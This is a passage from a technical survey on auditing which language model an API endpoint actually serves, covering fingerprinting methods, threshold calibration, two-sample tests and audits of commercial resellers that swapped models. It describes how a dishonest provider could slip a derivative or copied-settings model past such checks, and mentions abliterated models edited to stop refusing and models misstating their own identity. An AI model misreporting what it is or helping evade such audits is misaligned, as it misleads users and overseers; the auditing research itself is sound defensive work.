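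q ≤ (m + 2)α / (2ρ).

For 165 models, a hub close to everything (ρ = 1) and a tolerated rate of 0.1%, q can be at most 8.4%. This means that in more than nine out of ten hub-free libraries, the operator must set a threshold stricter than c, even though the library contains no evidence that this is needed, and will therefore also reject genuine matches at distance c. If being a hub is a property of the model, the operator can improve this only by adding models to the library, not by collecting more answers from each one.

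The theorem covers every method of computing a threshold from the library alone. It is a worst-case result, since the guarantee must hold for any exchangeable population, including ones with extreme hubs. Khazem does not know how close real encoders come to the limit.

### The COVE test

Khazem's test, COVE, avoids this problem by using the trial's own distances. It ranks the trial pair, the served model and the reference, by distance among all the pairs that the library and these two trial models form together. A library of 165 gives N = 167 × 166 / 2 = 13,861 pairs: 13,530 within the library, 330 between a trial model and a library model, and the trial pair itself. The trial pair's rank R is one plus the number of other pairs that are at least as close. COVE accepts the match if R/N ≤ α.

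At α = 0.1%, for example, COVE accepts if the rank R is at most 13. Suppose seven library pairs are at least as close together as the trial pair, two library models are at least that close to the served model, and one is at least that close to the reference. Then R = 1 + 7 + 2 + 1 = 11, and COVE accepts. If six library models had been that close to the served model, R would be 15 and COVE would reject. A hub raises R because it lies close to many library models too.

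The guarantee follows from symmetry. If the two trial models are unrelated and come from the same population as the library, their pair is no more likely than any other to rank among the closest k, so its chance of doing so is at most k/N. This holds even if the pairs are not independent.

Khazem compares COVE with two valid rules that use only the library. The first pools all the library pairs. Since it leaves out the 330 pairs that involve a trial model, it has to allow for all of them being closer than the trial pair, so it cannot accept anything until the tolerated rank reaches 331. The second divides the library into 82 pairs that share no model and accepts if the trial pair is closer than all of them.

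| Rule | Lowest guaranteed false-match rate at which it can accept (165 models) |
|---|---|
| All library pairs, with an allowance for the trial | 331/13,861, or 2.4% |
| 82 separate library pairs | 1/83, or 1.2% |
| COVE | 1/13,861, or 0.007% |

Khazem tested the rules on six collections of photographs (everyday objects, products, birds, cars, clothes and landmarks) with eight image encoders. Each run used a random set of identities for calibration, then tested 500,000 non-matching and 20,000 matching pairs from the remaining identities. Across 903 comparisons, COVE's median false-match rate was 1.001 times the target, and the rate never differed significantly from the target. The usual method, which takes a quantile of all the library pairs, exceeded its target by more than a tenth in 36% of cases and reached 2.87 times the target in the worst case.

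Adding a common safety margin to the usual method did not make the threshold reliable. Some operators choose a threshold that should keep the false-match rate below the target with 95% confidence, but they calculate that confidence as if the pairs were independent. The false-match rate should then exceed the target in 5% of libraries. It did so in a median of 8% when the library had at most 30 identities and 42% when it had at least 3,000. The overconfidence grew with more data because the number of pairs increases much faster than the number of identities.

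When neither library-only rule could accept any pairs, COVE typically accepted as many genuine pairs as an ideal threshold calculated from the whole population (the median ratio was 100%). But even an ideal threshold can accept few genuine pairs at a strict false-match rate. With 300 identities and a rate of 0.01%, it accepted only 29% of the genuine pairs from one of the better encoders on everyday objects, and COVE accepted 27%. An auditor working at such a rate would reject most honest providers unless the fingerprints were much more distinctive than these embeddings.

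COVE's guarantee is an average over libraries and over trials with different references, while an auditor cares about one reference, the audited checkpoint. For any particular trial model, Khazem proves only that the false-match rate is at most k/(m + 1), where k is the highest rank that COVE accepts and m is the number of library models. With 165 library models and k = 1, this bound is 1/166, or 0.6%, compared with an average rate of 0.007%. At an average rate of 1%, k is 138 and the bound is 83%, which is almost no protection if the audited checkpoint is a hub. The same reasoning supports a simpler test that accepts only if the endpoint is closer to the audited checkpoint than all 165 library models are. Its false-match rate for that checkpoint is at most 0.6%, again provided that the substitute comes from the same population as the library.

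### Why a derivative falls outside the guarantee

Khazem studied image embeddings and unrelated impostors, and excluded deliberate look-alikes. COVE's mathematics applies to any symmetric distance, so an auditor could run it on fingerprints of language models, but it is doubtful that exchangeability would hold. When Khazem calibrated on six categories of products and tested on six others, COVE's false-match rate ranged from 0.33 to 2.48 times the guaranteed level. Calibrating on last year's models could be just as unreliable for testing this year's.

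Exchangeability also fails if the substitute is in the library, which is likely when a provider serves a popular open model. Khazem proves that a more cautious version of COVE can handle one overlapping model if that model is chosen at random, but does not test this version.

Models derived from the audited one are the most serious problem. A fine-tuned or compressed version of the audited checkpoint may be closer to it than any two unrelated models are to each other, and COVE would then accept it nearly every time. The guarantee would still be true, since it covers only unrelated models, but it would be useless for detecting these changes. Another model tuned to resemble the audited one raises the same problem.

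In Bruckner's data, Cogito v2.1, which its developer trained from a DeepSeek model, lies between 0.27 and 0.31 from three DeepSeek checkpoints. These distances are smaller than 95% of those between different models. Yet 10 of 34 pairs in which two hosts served nominally the same model were farther apart than the closest 5% of different-model pairs. A threshold loose enough to accept all 34 pairs would also accept Cogito as DeepSeek. Derived models do not always stay close to their source, however. One of Nvidia's derivatives of Llama 3.3 was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama.

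An auditor who worries about derivatives should therefore calibrate the threshold on derivatives. The auditor could make n altered copies of the audited checkpoint by fine-tuning, quantizing and editing it in different ways, and accept an endpoint only if it is closer to the checkpoint than every copy. A new derivative made by the same random process would pass with probability at most 1/(n + 1), so limiting that probability to 1% takes 99 copies, and limiting it to 0.1% takes 999. An endpoint serving the audited model might fail if some copies are only slightly altered. The bound also may not hold if the provider alters the model differently from the auditor.

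### Adjusting distances against a cohort

Engineers also try to put all identities on one scale after training. Score normalisation compares each distance with the distances to a cohort, a set of other identities:

z = (D − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the distances between the claimed identity and the cohort. This version is called Z-norm. T-norm, the version that Phillips and colleagues describe, uses the new sample's distances instead, S-norm averages the two results, and adaptive S-norm uses only the closest cohort members. Li and Lee (2026), in *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Back-End for Speaker Verification*, point out that the adaptive version treats all the selected members as equally reliable, and propose to weight them.

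Using the library itself as the cohort, which is the obvious choice, can make identification much less accurate. *Using the Enrollment Gallery as Evidence* (Heo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on recordings of Korean meetings. Without normalisation, the system correctly named the speaker in 82% of the enrolled people's speech segments, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Three forms of normalisation raised the share named correctly to about 85% with an external cohort of 2,170 recordings, but lowered it to between 42% and 48% when the other enrolled speakers served as the cohort.

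The cause was that many speakers had enrolled in the same meeting, so their recordings shared a room and a microphone and clustered together. Normalisation corrected for this similarity, but the same people's later recordings, made elsewhere, did not share it. The system then rejected some speakers almost every time and gave too many false alarms for others. On an artificial benchmark with nearly uniform sound, the library did about as well as the external cohort.

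Model families form clusters too. Suppose the auditor accepts an endpoint when z ≤ −2. A model with few relatives in the cohort might have a mean cohort distance of 0.46 with a standard deviation of 0.08, so an endpoint at a distance of 0.25 scores −2.6 and passes. A model with 29 relatives in the cohort might have a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 0.10, so an endpoint at the same distance scores −1.3 and fails. Related models really are alike, whereas speakers recorded on the same microphone only appear to be, so a stricter test makes sense if the provider might serve a relative. But here the strictness depends on how many relatives the auditor happened to enrol, which has little to do with that risk, so a separate, varied cohort is safer.

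COVE keeps its guarantee after normalisation if the cohort is independent of the library and the trial, and the formula treats both trial models alike, as S-norm does but Z-norm and T-norm do not. Khazem also tried a correction that makes it harder for items to match if they are close to many cohort members. It raised the share of genuine pairs accepted from 6% to 22% in one product test, but lowered it in about a quarter of cases across all the tests. Using a fifth of a 165-model library as the cohort would leave 132 models for calibration and raise COVE's lowest possible rate from 0.007% to 0.011%.

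### Reference data that go out of date

The choice of matching pairs matters as much as the choice of non-matching ones. Bruckner's matching pairs were halves of sets of answers collected over the same period and from the same mix of hosts, so they are probably closer together than an audit record and a check six months later. When the two sides of a pair came from different hosts serving the same model, the typical distance rose from 0.14 to 0.23, and the chance that a random matching pair was closer than a random non-matching one fell from 97% to 88%. An auditor who sets a threshold using split halves will therefore wrongly accuse more providers than the calibration suggests.

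Less is known about the effect of time. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a similar method, based on one-word answers, that still identified the right model out of 14 in 98% of cases on a later day. This is encouraging, but a threshold is reliable only if the distances themselves stay the same, not just their order. Bruckner did not measure drift over several months. Ristea and Mavroudis warn that a method calibrated to tell different models apart may not detect a change of configuration under the same model name.

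Auditors who hold the weights can produce new reference answers on their own machines for each check. For auditors who get reference answers from the developer's endpoint, old answers may no longer match an honest endpoint, and new ones may come from a different model. These auditors can at least keep the original answers and query a few openly published models on fixed hardware, both when they collect those answers and when they run the later check. If the answers of these control models have also changed, the measurement has probably changed, and the auditor should recalibrate before blaming the provider.

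## Can learned embeddings identify which language model is answering?

Twin networks need little redesign to work on language models. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) describes a tool that sends eight fixed queries to an application and infers from the answers which model it runs. Asking the model its name would be simpler, but few of the models tested could give it. Upstage's SOLAR and one of Google's Gemma models answered that they were GPT-3, and only one model reported its exact version. Such mistakes usually happen because developers train their models on text from other companies' models, most often OpenAI's.

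A useful query draws different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model when its system prompt or sampling settings change. Pasquini and colleagues collected about 50 candidate queries and built their set by repeatedly adding the one that raised accuracy most. Accuracy levelled off at eight queries. The final set includes a greeting that mixes English, French and Spanish, and questions about the size and cut-off date of the training data. Models often invent answers to the training-data questions, but the invented answers tend to differ between models.

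The tool turns the eight answers into one embedding:

1. A ready-made text encoder converts each query and each answer into a list of 1,024 numbers.
2. A trained layer compresses each query and its answer into a single list of 384 numbers.
3. A small transformer, the kind of network that language models are built on, combines the eight lists into one list of 384 numbers, ignoring the order of the queries.

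The embedding model is a twin network trained with a contrastive loss on pairs of answer sets. In a matching pair, both sets come from the same model under different system prompts and settings, so the network learns to ignore those differences. The training data covered 42 models, each in 75 simulated applications with varied temperatures and system prompts. About a fifth of the applications also told the model to reason step by step or gave it retrieved documents. None of the system prompts in the test had appeared in training.

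To enrol a model, the user collects its answers in several configurations and averages their embeddings. To identify an unknown model, the tool computes its embedding and picks the enrolled model with the highest cosine similarity. Enrolling a model requires no retraining, which would suit an auditor who has to add new releases regularly.

Song and AbdAlmageed (2022), in *Learning Robust Representations Of Generative Models Using Set-Based Artificial Fingerprints*, had already used contrastive training on sets of outputs to recognise image generators. Their network averaged the features of all the images in a set. They trained all the generators in their main collection on the same photographs of faces, so that differences between the images would come from the generators rather than the subject matter. The embeddings became stable at around 300 images per set. LLMmap needs only eight answers,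 probably because its developers could choose questions on which models disagree. With randomly chosen everyday requests, they needed up to 30 to reach 90% accuracy.

### Accuracy when the right model is on the list

Pasquini and colleagues compared the twin network with an ordinary classifier, which can only choose among the models in its training data.

| Test of LLMmap | Correct |
|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, 42 models | 95.4% |
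| Twin network, models included in training | 91.1% |
| Twin network, each model left out of training in turn | 81.3% |
| Twin network, ten newer models | 81.7% |

Pasquini and colleagues call the twin-network tests "open-set" because the user can add models that the network never saw in training. By the biometric definition, the tests are closed-set, since the database always contained the correct model. The 91% therefore doesn't measure how well the tool recognises that a model is missing from the database.

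For an auditor, the last two rows matter more than the first two, since the models to be checked will often be newer than the network. The loss of about ten points resembles the result with faces, where the twin network did much worse on people outside its training data. The network did no better on new models with relatives in the training data (81.4% correct) than on those without (82.0%). In most errors, it mistook a model for another member of the same family. The ordinary classifier had the same weakness, and its worst result, about 85%, was for a Llama model that it often mistook for a fine-tuned version of that model.

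Accuracy fell further on a longer list with more closely related models. In *DISTDNA*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) assembled 115 mostly small checkpoints. Seventeen are versions of two research models, and the versions of each model differ only in the random seed used in training. LLMmap's released network, trained on an earlier and mostly different set of models, identified the right checkpoint 63.6% of the time.

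Their own method, DistDNA, was right 81.3% of the time without any trained network beyond a ready-made text encoder. It puts 20 ordinary requests to a model four times each and compares the spread of answers to each request with the spread recorded for every enrolled checkpoint. In its simplest form, the squared distance between two models is

d² = (1/t) Σᵢ ‖μᵢ − νᵢ‖²,

where t is the number of requests, and μᵢ and νᵢ are the average embeddings of the two models' answers to request i. The full version also takes into account how widely the answers scatter around their average. Choosing the nearest checkpoint gave the 81.3%, and a classifier trained on the enrolled fingerprints raised it to 89.9%. On 86 live services from six model families, including many successive versions of the same model, the nearest fingerprint was right 86.8% of the time.

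The averages come from only a few answers, so two samples from the same model are some distance apart. Hu and colleagues proved that each sample adds V/R to the expected squared distance, where V is the variance of the answers and R is the number of answers per request. If V is 0.4, the expected squared distance between two samples from one model is 0.2 with four answers per request and 0.05 with sixteen. An auditor who set a threshold using sixteen answers and later checked an endpoint with four would therefore reject honest providers too often.

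Repeating a few requests many times also helps. In a test with 30 checkpoints and a trained classifier, accuracy with 80 answers was 99.8% when they came from five requests asked sixteen times each, and 92.4% when they came from 80 requests asked once each.

Multiple-choice questions can be more efficient still. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) identified 25 models with 99.0% accuracy from ten questions about arbitrary preferences. When asked to choose a colour of the rainbow, for example, GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 picked blue in all 20 trials, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked red. The method records how often each model picks each option, then selects the model most likely to have produced the observed choices. If one model picks blue 90% of the time and another 10%, a single "blue" favours the first by nine to one, and two such answers to independent questions favour it by 81 to one.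 CAPTA is designed for websites that want to know which model is operating a visiting AI agent, but an auditor could put the same questions to an endpoint.

A model's actions can identify it as well. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents, in which a program called a harness lets a language model read files, edit them and run commands. Its method, LIDAR, gives the agent three kinds of task, each in two versions. The tasks show whether the model checks its edits, how it recovers when a command temporarily fails, and what it does when a test contradicts the written specification. LIDAR used 272 measurements of this behaviour to identify 24 models, with accuracy between 91.4% and 98.9% depending on the harness. It needed separate reference data for each harness because a model behaves differently in different harnesses.

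### Changes of settings and changes of model

A provider can greatly change a model's answers without changing its weights. Hu and colleagues compared the effect of changing the temperature with the effect of switching checkpoints, using 41 checkpoints and a distance that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.8 moved a checkpoint's fingerprint by 0.975 on average, compared with a distance of 0.943 between two different checkpoints from the same family.

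DistDNA handles this by enrolling eight fingerprints per checkpoint, each at a different setting, and using whichever is nearest. In the test with 30 checkpoints, this raised the trained classifier's accuracy from 82% with one fingerprint to 99%. But if an auditor enrolled the audited checkpoint at only one temperature, any threshold loose enough to accept it at another temperature would also accept many of its siblings. The auditor should therefore fix the temperature in every request if the endpoint allows it, and otherwise enrol the checkpoint across the likely range of temperatures.

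The text surrounding a question also affects identification. Yan and colleagues tested their questions inside four agent programs, one of which, OpenClaw, adds a warning that outside content is untrusted. With ten answers, they recognised Claude Sonnet 5 every time in another program but only 67% of the time in OpenClaw. With thirty answers, the OpenClaw figure rose to 96.5%.

LLMmap's training treats all such variation as noise. Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026), in *FLIPS*, argue that a regulator needs to detect it, because a system prompt or a temperature can change whether a model behaves acceptably. They define an instance as a set of weights together with its system prompt and sampling settings, and try to tell instances apart. Their test set has 237 instances of 25 models, including quantized copies and five "abliterated" models, which have had their weights edited to stop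 them refusing requests.

FLIPS asks a model to write a random sequence of two symbols, such as 0 and 1 or "car" and "sun". Models do this badly. For most pairs of words, the model gave the two options probabilities within a factor of two of each other less than a quarter of the time, so the sequence depends more on the model's biases than on chance. FLIPS computes 57 statistics from each sequence, many of them from a standard set of tests for random number generators, and a classifier uses these to identify the instance. With 32 sequences, it identified the correct instance 76.6% of the time, while LLMmap, retrained on the same instances, reached at most 33.4%. FLIPS almost never misidentified the underlying model, and most of its errors concerned the system prompt or the quantization.

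Pasquini and colleagues measured how far five derivatives of Llama 3.1 8B lay from the original. The abliterated version was the closest, because most of its answers had not changed. A version fine-tuned on medical text was the farthest, partly because it now claimed to come from OpenAI. This measure is a poor fit for a safety auditor, who cares about which answers have changed, because it reflects how many have. Richardeau and colleagues found that LLMmap usually labelled abliterated models as the originals. FLIPS made this mistake less often, and recognised about 75% of samples from abliterated models that it had enrolled.

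### Models missing from the list

All these accuracies assume that the right model is enrolled. To reject models that are not, Pasquini and colleagues first tried a fixed cut-off on the distance to the nearest match, but this was unreliable because the typical distance varied from model to model. They instead trained a second classifier on six summary statistics of the distances to all enrolled models, such as their average and spread. In tests on the ten newer models, which were enrolled in only half the trials, this classifier was right 82.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

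Later tests of the same detector gave much worse results. The table shows how often each method correctly named an enrolled model and how often it mistook an unenrolled model for an enrolled one.

| Method | Enrolled / missing models | Enrolled models named correctly | Missing models given a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistDNA, distance threshold | 24 / 6 | 83.0% | 83.5% |
| DistDNA, trained detector | 24 / 6 | 86.4% | 52.2% |
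| LLMmap, on the same checkpoints | 24 / 6 | 43.0% | 53.0% |
| LIDAR, coding agents | 16 / 4 | 71–76% | 12–15% |
| LLMmap, on the same agents | 16 / 4 | 46–56% | 90–100% |
| CAPTA, 5% target | 20 / 5 | 94.7% | 10.1% |
| CAPTA, 1% target | 20 / 5 | 98.6% | 20.3% |

Hu and colleagues set both DistDNA rules, a distance threshold and a trained detector, to accept about 95% of samples from enrolled models. The distance threshold also accepted more than four in five samples from models that were not enrolled. The detector, which learned from trials that temporarily left out some enrolled models, accepted about half of those samples. A stricter setting reduced this to 18% but wrongly rejected 15.5% of samples from enrolled models.

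CAPTA's results are much better. The percentages in its rows of the table are the shares of enrolled models' samples that Yan and colleagues allowed the test to reject. Part of the advantage may come from the test itself, since their 25 models come from ten families and they had optimised the questions to separate models. Lengthening the list of enrolled models from five to 20 reduced the share of unlisted models they rejected at the 5% target from 97.9% to 89.9%.

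In the coding-agent study, every missing model came from a family with two enrolled members, which made the test harder in this respect. LIDAR did well at rejecting the missing models, but Wang and colleagues had only four for the final test, too few to show how it would handle the next release. Rejecting models this readily also meant that LIDAR correctly named only about three quarters of the enrolled models, far fewer than when every model was enrolled.

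Richardeau and colleagues had the hardest task, because most of the instances they withheld differed from an enrolled one in only one respect. They withheld a tenth of the instances, and FLIPS flagged 41% of the samples from these as unknown, but only 23% of its flags were correct. In 1,000 samples, about 96 of them from withheld instances, it would raise about 172 flags, of which about 133 would be false alarms. Detection improved considerably when every withheld instance differed from all enrolled ones in at least two respects.

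Auditing a provider's claim is somewhat easier than these figures suggest. A missing model accepted under the wrong name passes the audit only if the provider claimed that name. If DistDNA's trained detector accepts 52% of samples from missing models and spreads them evenly over 24 names, about 2% would pass as any particular model.

But a provider's substitute is unlikely to be an unrelated model. In FLIPS, for 91% of the samples from instances that were not enrolled, the closest enrolled instance differed from the true one in a single respect. Whether a lightly altered copy of the audited checkpoint passes therefore depends almost entirely on the rejection step. Most of these methods are weakest at this step, and a one-to-one test of the endpoint needs it just as much.

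Wang and colleagues propose a sensible way to report the result. If the method accepts a match, the evidence supports the claim when the matched model is the claimed one and contradicts it otherwise. If the method rejects every match, the verdict is "unknown", which does not identify the model being served. They add that even a match does not establish that two models share the same weights.

### Ox Alpha

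On 20 August 2026, a free model with no named developer appeared as Ox Alpha on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. Users tried about 300 times to get it to reveal its identity but never got a credible answer. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) describes an analysis that placed it in the GLM-5.3 line from the Chinese company Zhipu AI three days after it appeared.

The analysis relied mainly on technical details of the service. Of 422 models in OpenRouter's catalogue, only six had the same limits on the length of inputs and outputs, and a fuller comparison of settings pointed to GLM-5.3. Xi then examined token counts. A language model's tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and services report how many tokens each request used. Let T(u) be the number of tokens in a user's text u, and suppose two services add hidden instructions s₁ and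 s₂. If they use the same tokenizer, the difference between their counts is

(T(s₁) + T(u)) − (T(s₂) + T(u)) = T(s₁) − T(s₂),

which is the same for every text. Ox Alpha's count was 75 tokens higher than GLM-5.3's on every text in the main comparison. A model from another family also differed by a constant 75 tokens on short texts, but on a larger set the difference ranged from 69 to 77, which ruled it out.

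On 26 August Zhipu AI revealed that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash. Xi had named the right family and version line but not the variant. The token counts could not have identified the variant, because GLM-5.2 gave the same constant difference of 75 and GLM-5.3-Flash uses the same tokenizer despite its new architecture. A separate community investigation had also found the right family, but its questions about the model's knowledge pointed to the older GLM-5. Nobody had published a timestamped prediction before the announcement, so Xi's conclusion rests on dated measurement files.

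Xi could not tell the variants apart by asking them questions either. After the announcement, Xi put LLMmap's eight queries to GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash three times each. For 14 of the 16 model-query pairs, the wording changed between identical requests. Both models answered that they were GLM from Z.ai, Zhipu AI's international brand, and their refusals and answer formats did not distinguish them. Xi compared the answers without retraining LLMmap's network, which predates both models, and a retrained one might have found a difference.

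If an auditor had examined GLM-5.3 and the provider had then served GLM-5.3-Flash under that name, the token counts and the models' own statements would both have matched the provider's claim. The catalogue listed different reasoning settings for the two models, but a dishonest provider could have copied the audited model's settings.

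## Can outputs alone confirm that an endpoint serves the model it claims?

Xi had to search for Ox Alpha among hundreds of models because its provider had not said what it was. An auditor usually has a claim to test, so they need to compare the endpoint only with a trusted copy of the claimed model, called the reference. The reference can be the published weights running on the auditor's own machine, or the developer's official service.

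Statisticians treat such a comparison as a test of a null hypothesis, an assumption that the data may refute. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, write the null hypothesis for this case as

P_endpoint(y | x, c) = P_reference(y | x, c) for every audited request,

where x is a prompt, c is the settings that the auditor asks for, and P is the probability of the answer y. The test produces a p-value, which is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The auditor rejects the provider's claim if the p-value is below a chosen level, often 5%. That level is the intended false-non-match rate, so an honest provider should fail one check in 20. The test's power is the share of real differences that it catches.

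Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because almost every endpoint passes a test with very few queries. Even a perfect match would show only that two models behave alike on the chosen prompts. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) distinguishes claims about an exact checkpoint, a named variant and a model family. It reserves exact-checkpoint claims for cases with evidence about the released weights.

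A model often answers the same request differently the next time, so comparing answers word for word doesn't work. Settings and serving software also affect the answers, and Miao and colleagues cite earlier experiments with quantized, smaller and older substitutes in which simple comparisons could fail for this reason. The auditor therefore has to collect many answers from both the endpoint and the audited model and compare their distributions.

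### The two-sample test

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this with a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It compares the similarity of answers from the same source with the similarity of answers from different sources:

MMD = (average similarity within the reference's answers) + (average similarity within the endpoint's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

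If both sets come from the same model, the three averages are equal apart from chance, and the MMD is close to zero. Suppose two reference answers have the same word in 12 of 50 positions on average, two endpoint answers also match in 12, but a reference answer and an endpoint answer match in only 9. The MMD is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To check whether chance could explain this, the auditor can pool all the answers, shuffle the labels "reference" and "endpoint" many times, and recalculate the MMD after each shuffle. If 1% of the shuffles give 6 or more, the p-value is about 1%.

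How well the test works depends heavily on the measure of similarity. Counting only identical answers is useless for long texts, which almost never repeat exactly. Gao and colleagues got the best results by counting the positions where two answers have the same token, as in the example. They asked models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages, with an average of ten answers per snippet. At the 5% significance level, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the wording). It was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones.

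The test also detected a copy of Llama 3 8B more than half the time when the copy had been fine-tuned for a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts were not. Swaps between unrelated models were even easier to detect. Even with plain text instead of tokens, the test caught all of these swaps and about three quarters of the swaps between two Llama models.

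In the summer of 2024, they applied the test to 31 endpoints where nine companies served four Llama models. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as the genuine model, and flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those of both versions. Eleven endpoints failed, and no audit cost more than a dollar.

The failed tests show that the answers had a different distribution, but not why. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But its answers to one prompt were nearly the same each time, which a lower sampling temperature could explain without any change of model. The distance between two endpoints was also only a moderate guide to quality, explaining 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed on programming problems.

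*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* describes a later alternative for auditors who can run the authentic model themselves. The auditor scores each of the endpoint's answers and ranks it among the local model's answers to the same prompt. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely.

### Audits of commercial endpoints since 2024

Closed models are harder to check because only their developers can run them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", which resell access to models such as GPT-5 without documenting where the requests go. The study found 17 of these services in the code of 187 research papers and used LLMmap to test 24 endpoints at three of them. Eleven endpoints failed the test, and another three were unusually far from the official model. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84%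 through Google's service and about 37% through each of the three resellers.

An unstable service could also cause the drop in accuracy, so Zhang and colleagues do not treat the drop as proof of a swap. They suggest substitution only when the fingerprint matches a specific other model, and they regard even a match as supporting evidence rather than proof. This caution is sensible because LLMmap misidentified between 9% and 19% of models in its developers' tests of the twin network. But errors at that rate would not explain 11 failures out of 24.

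*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) looks for questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. Most models answer common questions correctly but may guess differently each time on very obscure ones. Between these are questions to which one model keeps giving the same answer, often a wrong one, that other models give less often. In tests with four models, the reference model repeated its recorded answers to such questions 84–93% of the time, while other models gave the same answers 44–79% of the time.

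The decision rule allows for inconsistency in the reference's answers. Suppose the reference's answers differ from its recorded ones on 8 of 100 questions when the auditor asks again. The method takes the upper 99% confidence limit of that rate, about 17%, as the most disagreement that an endpoint serving the claimed model should show. An endpoint then fails if it disagrees on at least 24 of 100 questions, which would happen less than 5% of the time if the true disagreement rate were 17%.

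In a controlled test, this rule caught all 155 substitutions by a model in the same price tier or a cheaper one. It also passed all 16 honest controls, but that is too few to rule out the possibility that it wrongly flags as many as 17% of honest endpoints. Fang and colleagues flagged seven of 28 endpoints on six commercial platforms.

The newest of these audits, in *Forty Questions*, covered 96 endpoints for 13 open models on OpenRouter. It compared each endpoint's one-word answers with those of 94 enrolled models, and for 92 endpoints the best match was the model claimed. One of the four exceptions, sold as Llama 4 Maverick, was clearly a substitution. It gave answers typical of Google's Gemma 4, called itself Gemma 4 when asked, and for every message billed the number of tokens Gemma 4 would use. Another matched the claimed model with its reasoning mode turned off. The other two are unresolved,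 and one is the developer's own service.

| Audit | Endpoints | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | 31, open Llama models | 11 differed from the published weights at both precisions |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 24, undocumented resellers | 11 failed a fingerprint check |
| Fang and colleagues, 2026 | 28, relay services | 7 disagreed with the reference too often |
| *Forty Questions*, 2026 | 96, open models on OpenRouter | 4 matched another model best; 1 was clearly a swap |

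These figures don't give a single rate of cheating, because undocumented resellers probably swap models more often than hosts on an established marketplace, and because the standards of proof differ. A fine-tuned or quantized copy would usually pass the test in *Forty Questions*, since the claimed model would still be the best match. When the same audit compared each endpoint with other hosts of the same model, 22 of the 96 differed. This one sample therefore has 1, 4 or 22 suspicious endpoints, depending on what counts as a mismatch.

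### One-word answers and the cost of a check

Bruckner's study of 165 models also shows how much certainty a given number of queries can provide. Bruckner used 40 probes, ten in each of four languages, and most models answered each probe 30 times at a temperature of 1. Collecting all 326,047 answers cost $34.44. The models' answers were very predictable. Asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max always chose 42, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

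The distance between two models is the Jensen–Shannon divergence of their answers, averaged over the probes. For distributions p and q with average m,

JSD(p, q) = H(m) − ½(H(p) + H(q)),

where H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. Entropy is 0 for an answer that never varies and 1 for a fair coin. If one model always says "blue" and another says "blue" and "red" equally often, the average is 75% blue and 25% red, which has an entropy of 0.81. The divergence is 0.81 − ½(0 + 1) = 0.31.

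The equal error rate of 7.3% is for all 40 probes. With random subsets of them it is higher:

| Probes | Queries, at 15 answers each | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 32 | 480 | 8.4% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

The first 120 queries bring most of the improvement, and going from 240 to 600 removes only about a quarter of the remaining errors. Some pairs of models may answer alike. Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was at a distance of 0.141 from a Qwen model, about the typical distance between two halves of one model's answers. In *Forty Questions* the two were again each other's closest match. A check of this kind could easily mistake one for the other, though this does not prove that Writer built Palmyra X5 from Qwen.

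Using a reference from a different host lowers the area under the curve (AUC) from 0.971 to 0.880. The AUC is the chance that a random matching pair is closer than a random non-matching one. Ten of the 34 same-model pairs of hosts were farther apart than the closest 5% of different-model pairs, a fairly low bar. GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure and on OpenAI's own service counted as notable at 0.39 apart, which is less than the typical distance of 0.46 between two different models. The largest distance was 0.72, between a small Llama model's answers at two hosts.

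Bruckner lists updated weights, permitted quantization and caching as possible innocent explanations. The distances alone are not enough to tell whether all ten pairs had innocent explanations. If they did, a threshold loose enough to pass 5% of different models would still reject 29% of genuine matches across hosts. The study left out models whose hidden reasoning cannot be turned off, including OpenAI's o-series, so its error rates do not cover them.

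Miao and colleagues reached much lower error rates by collecting more answers to fewer questions. Their audit puts five multiple-choice prompts to an endpoint 50 times each, and compares the counts with 1,000 stored answers per prompt from the reference. A chi-squared test, which measures how far the counts differ from what a shared distribution would produce, gives a p-value for each prompt. The method then combines the five using the Cauchy formula

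T = average of tan(π(½ − p)), combined p-value = ½ − arctan(T)/π.

A p-value of 0.5 adds nothing to T, while a very small one adds a great deal, so one revealing prompt is enough to make the combined p-value small even if the others show no difference. For example, if four prompts have p-values of 0.5 and the fifth has 0.0001, the combined p-value is 0.0005.

The experiments covered all 240 ordered pairs of 16 models, including close relatives such as GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. For the four claimed models examined in detail, the audit was right more than 99.5% of the time and cost between $0.003 and $0.048. But that average gives the single honest control the same weight as each of the 15 substitutes, so it is a poor measure of false accusations. An audit that caught every substitute but wrongly rejected 8% of honest endpoints would also score 99.5%.

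### How often a flag is right

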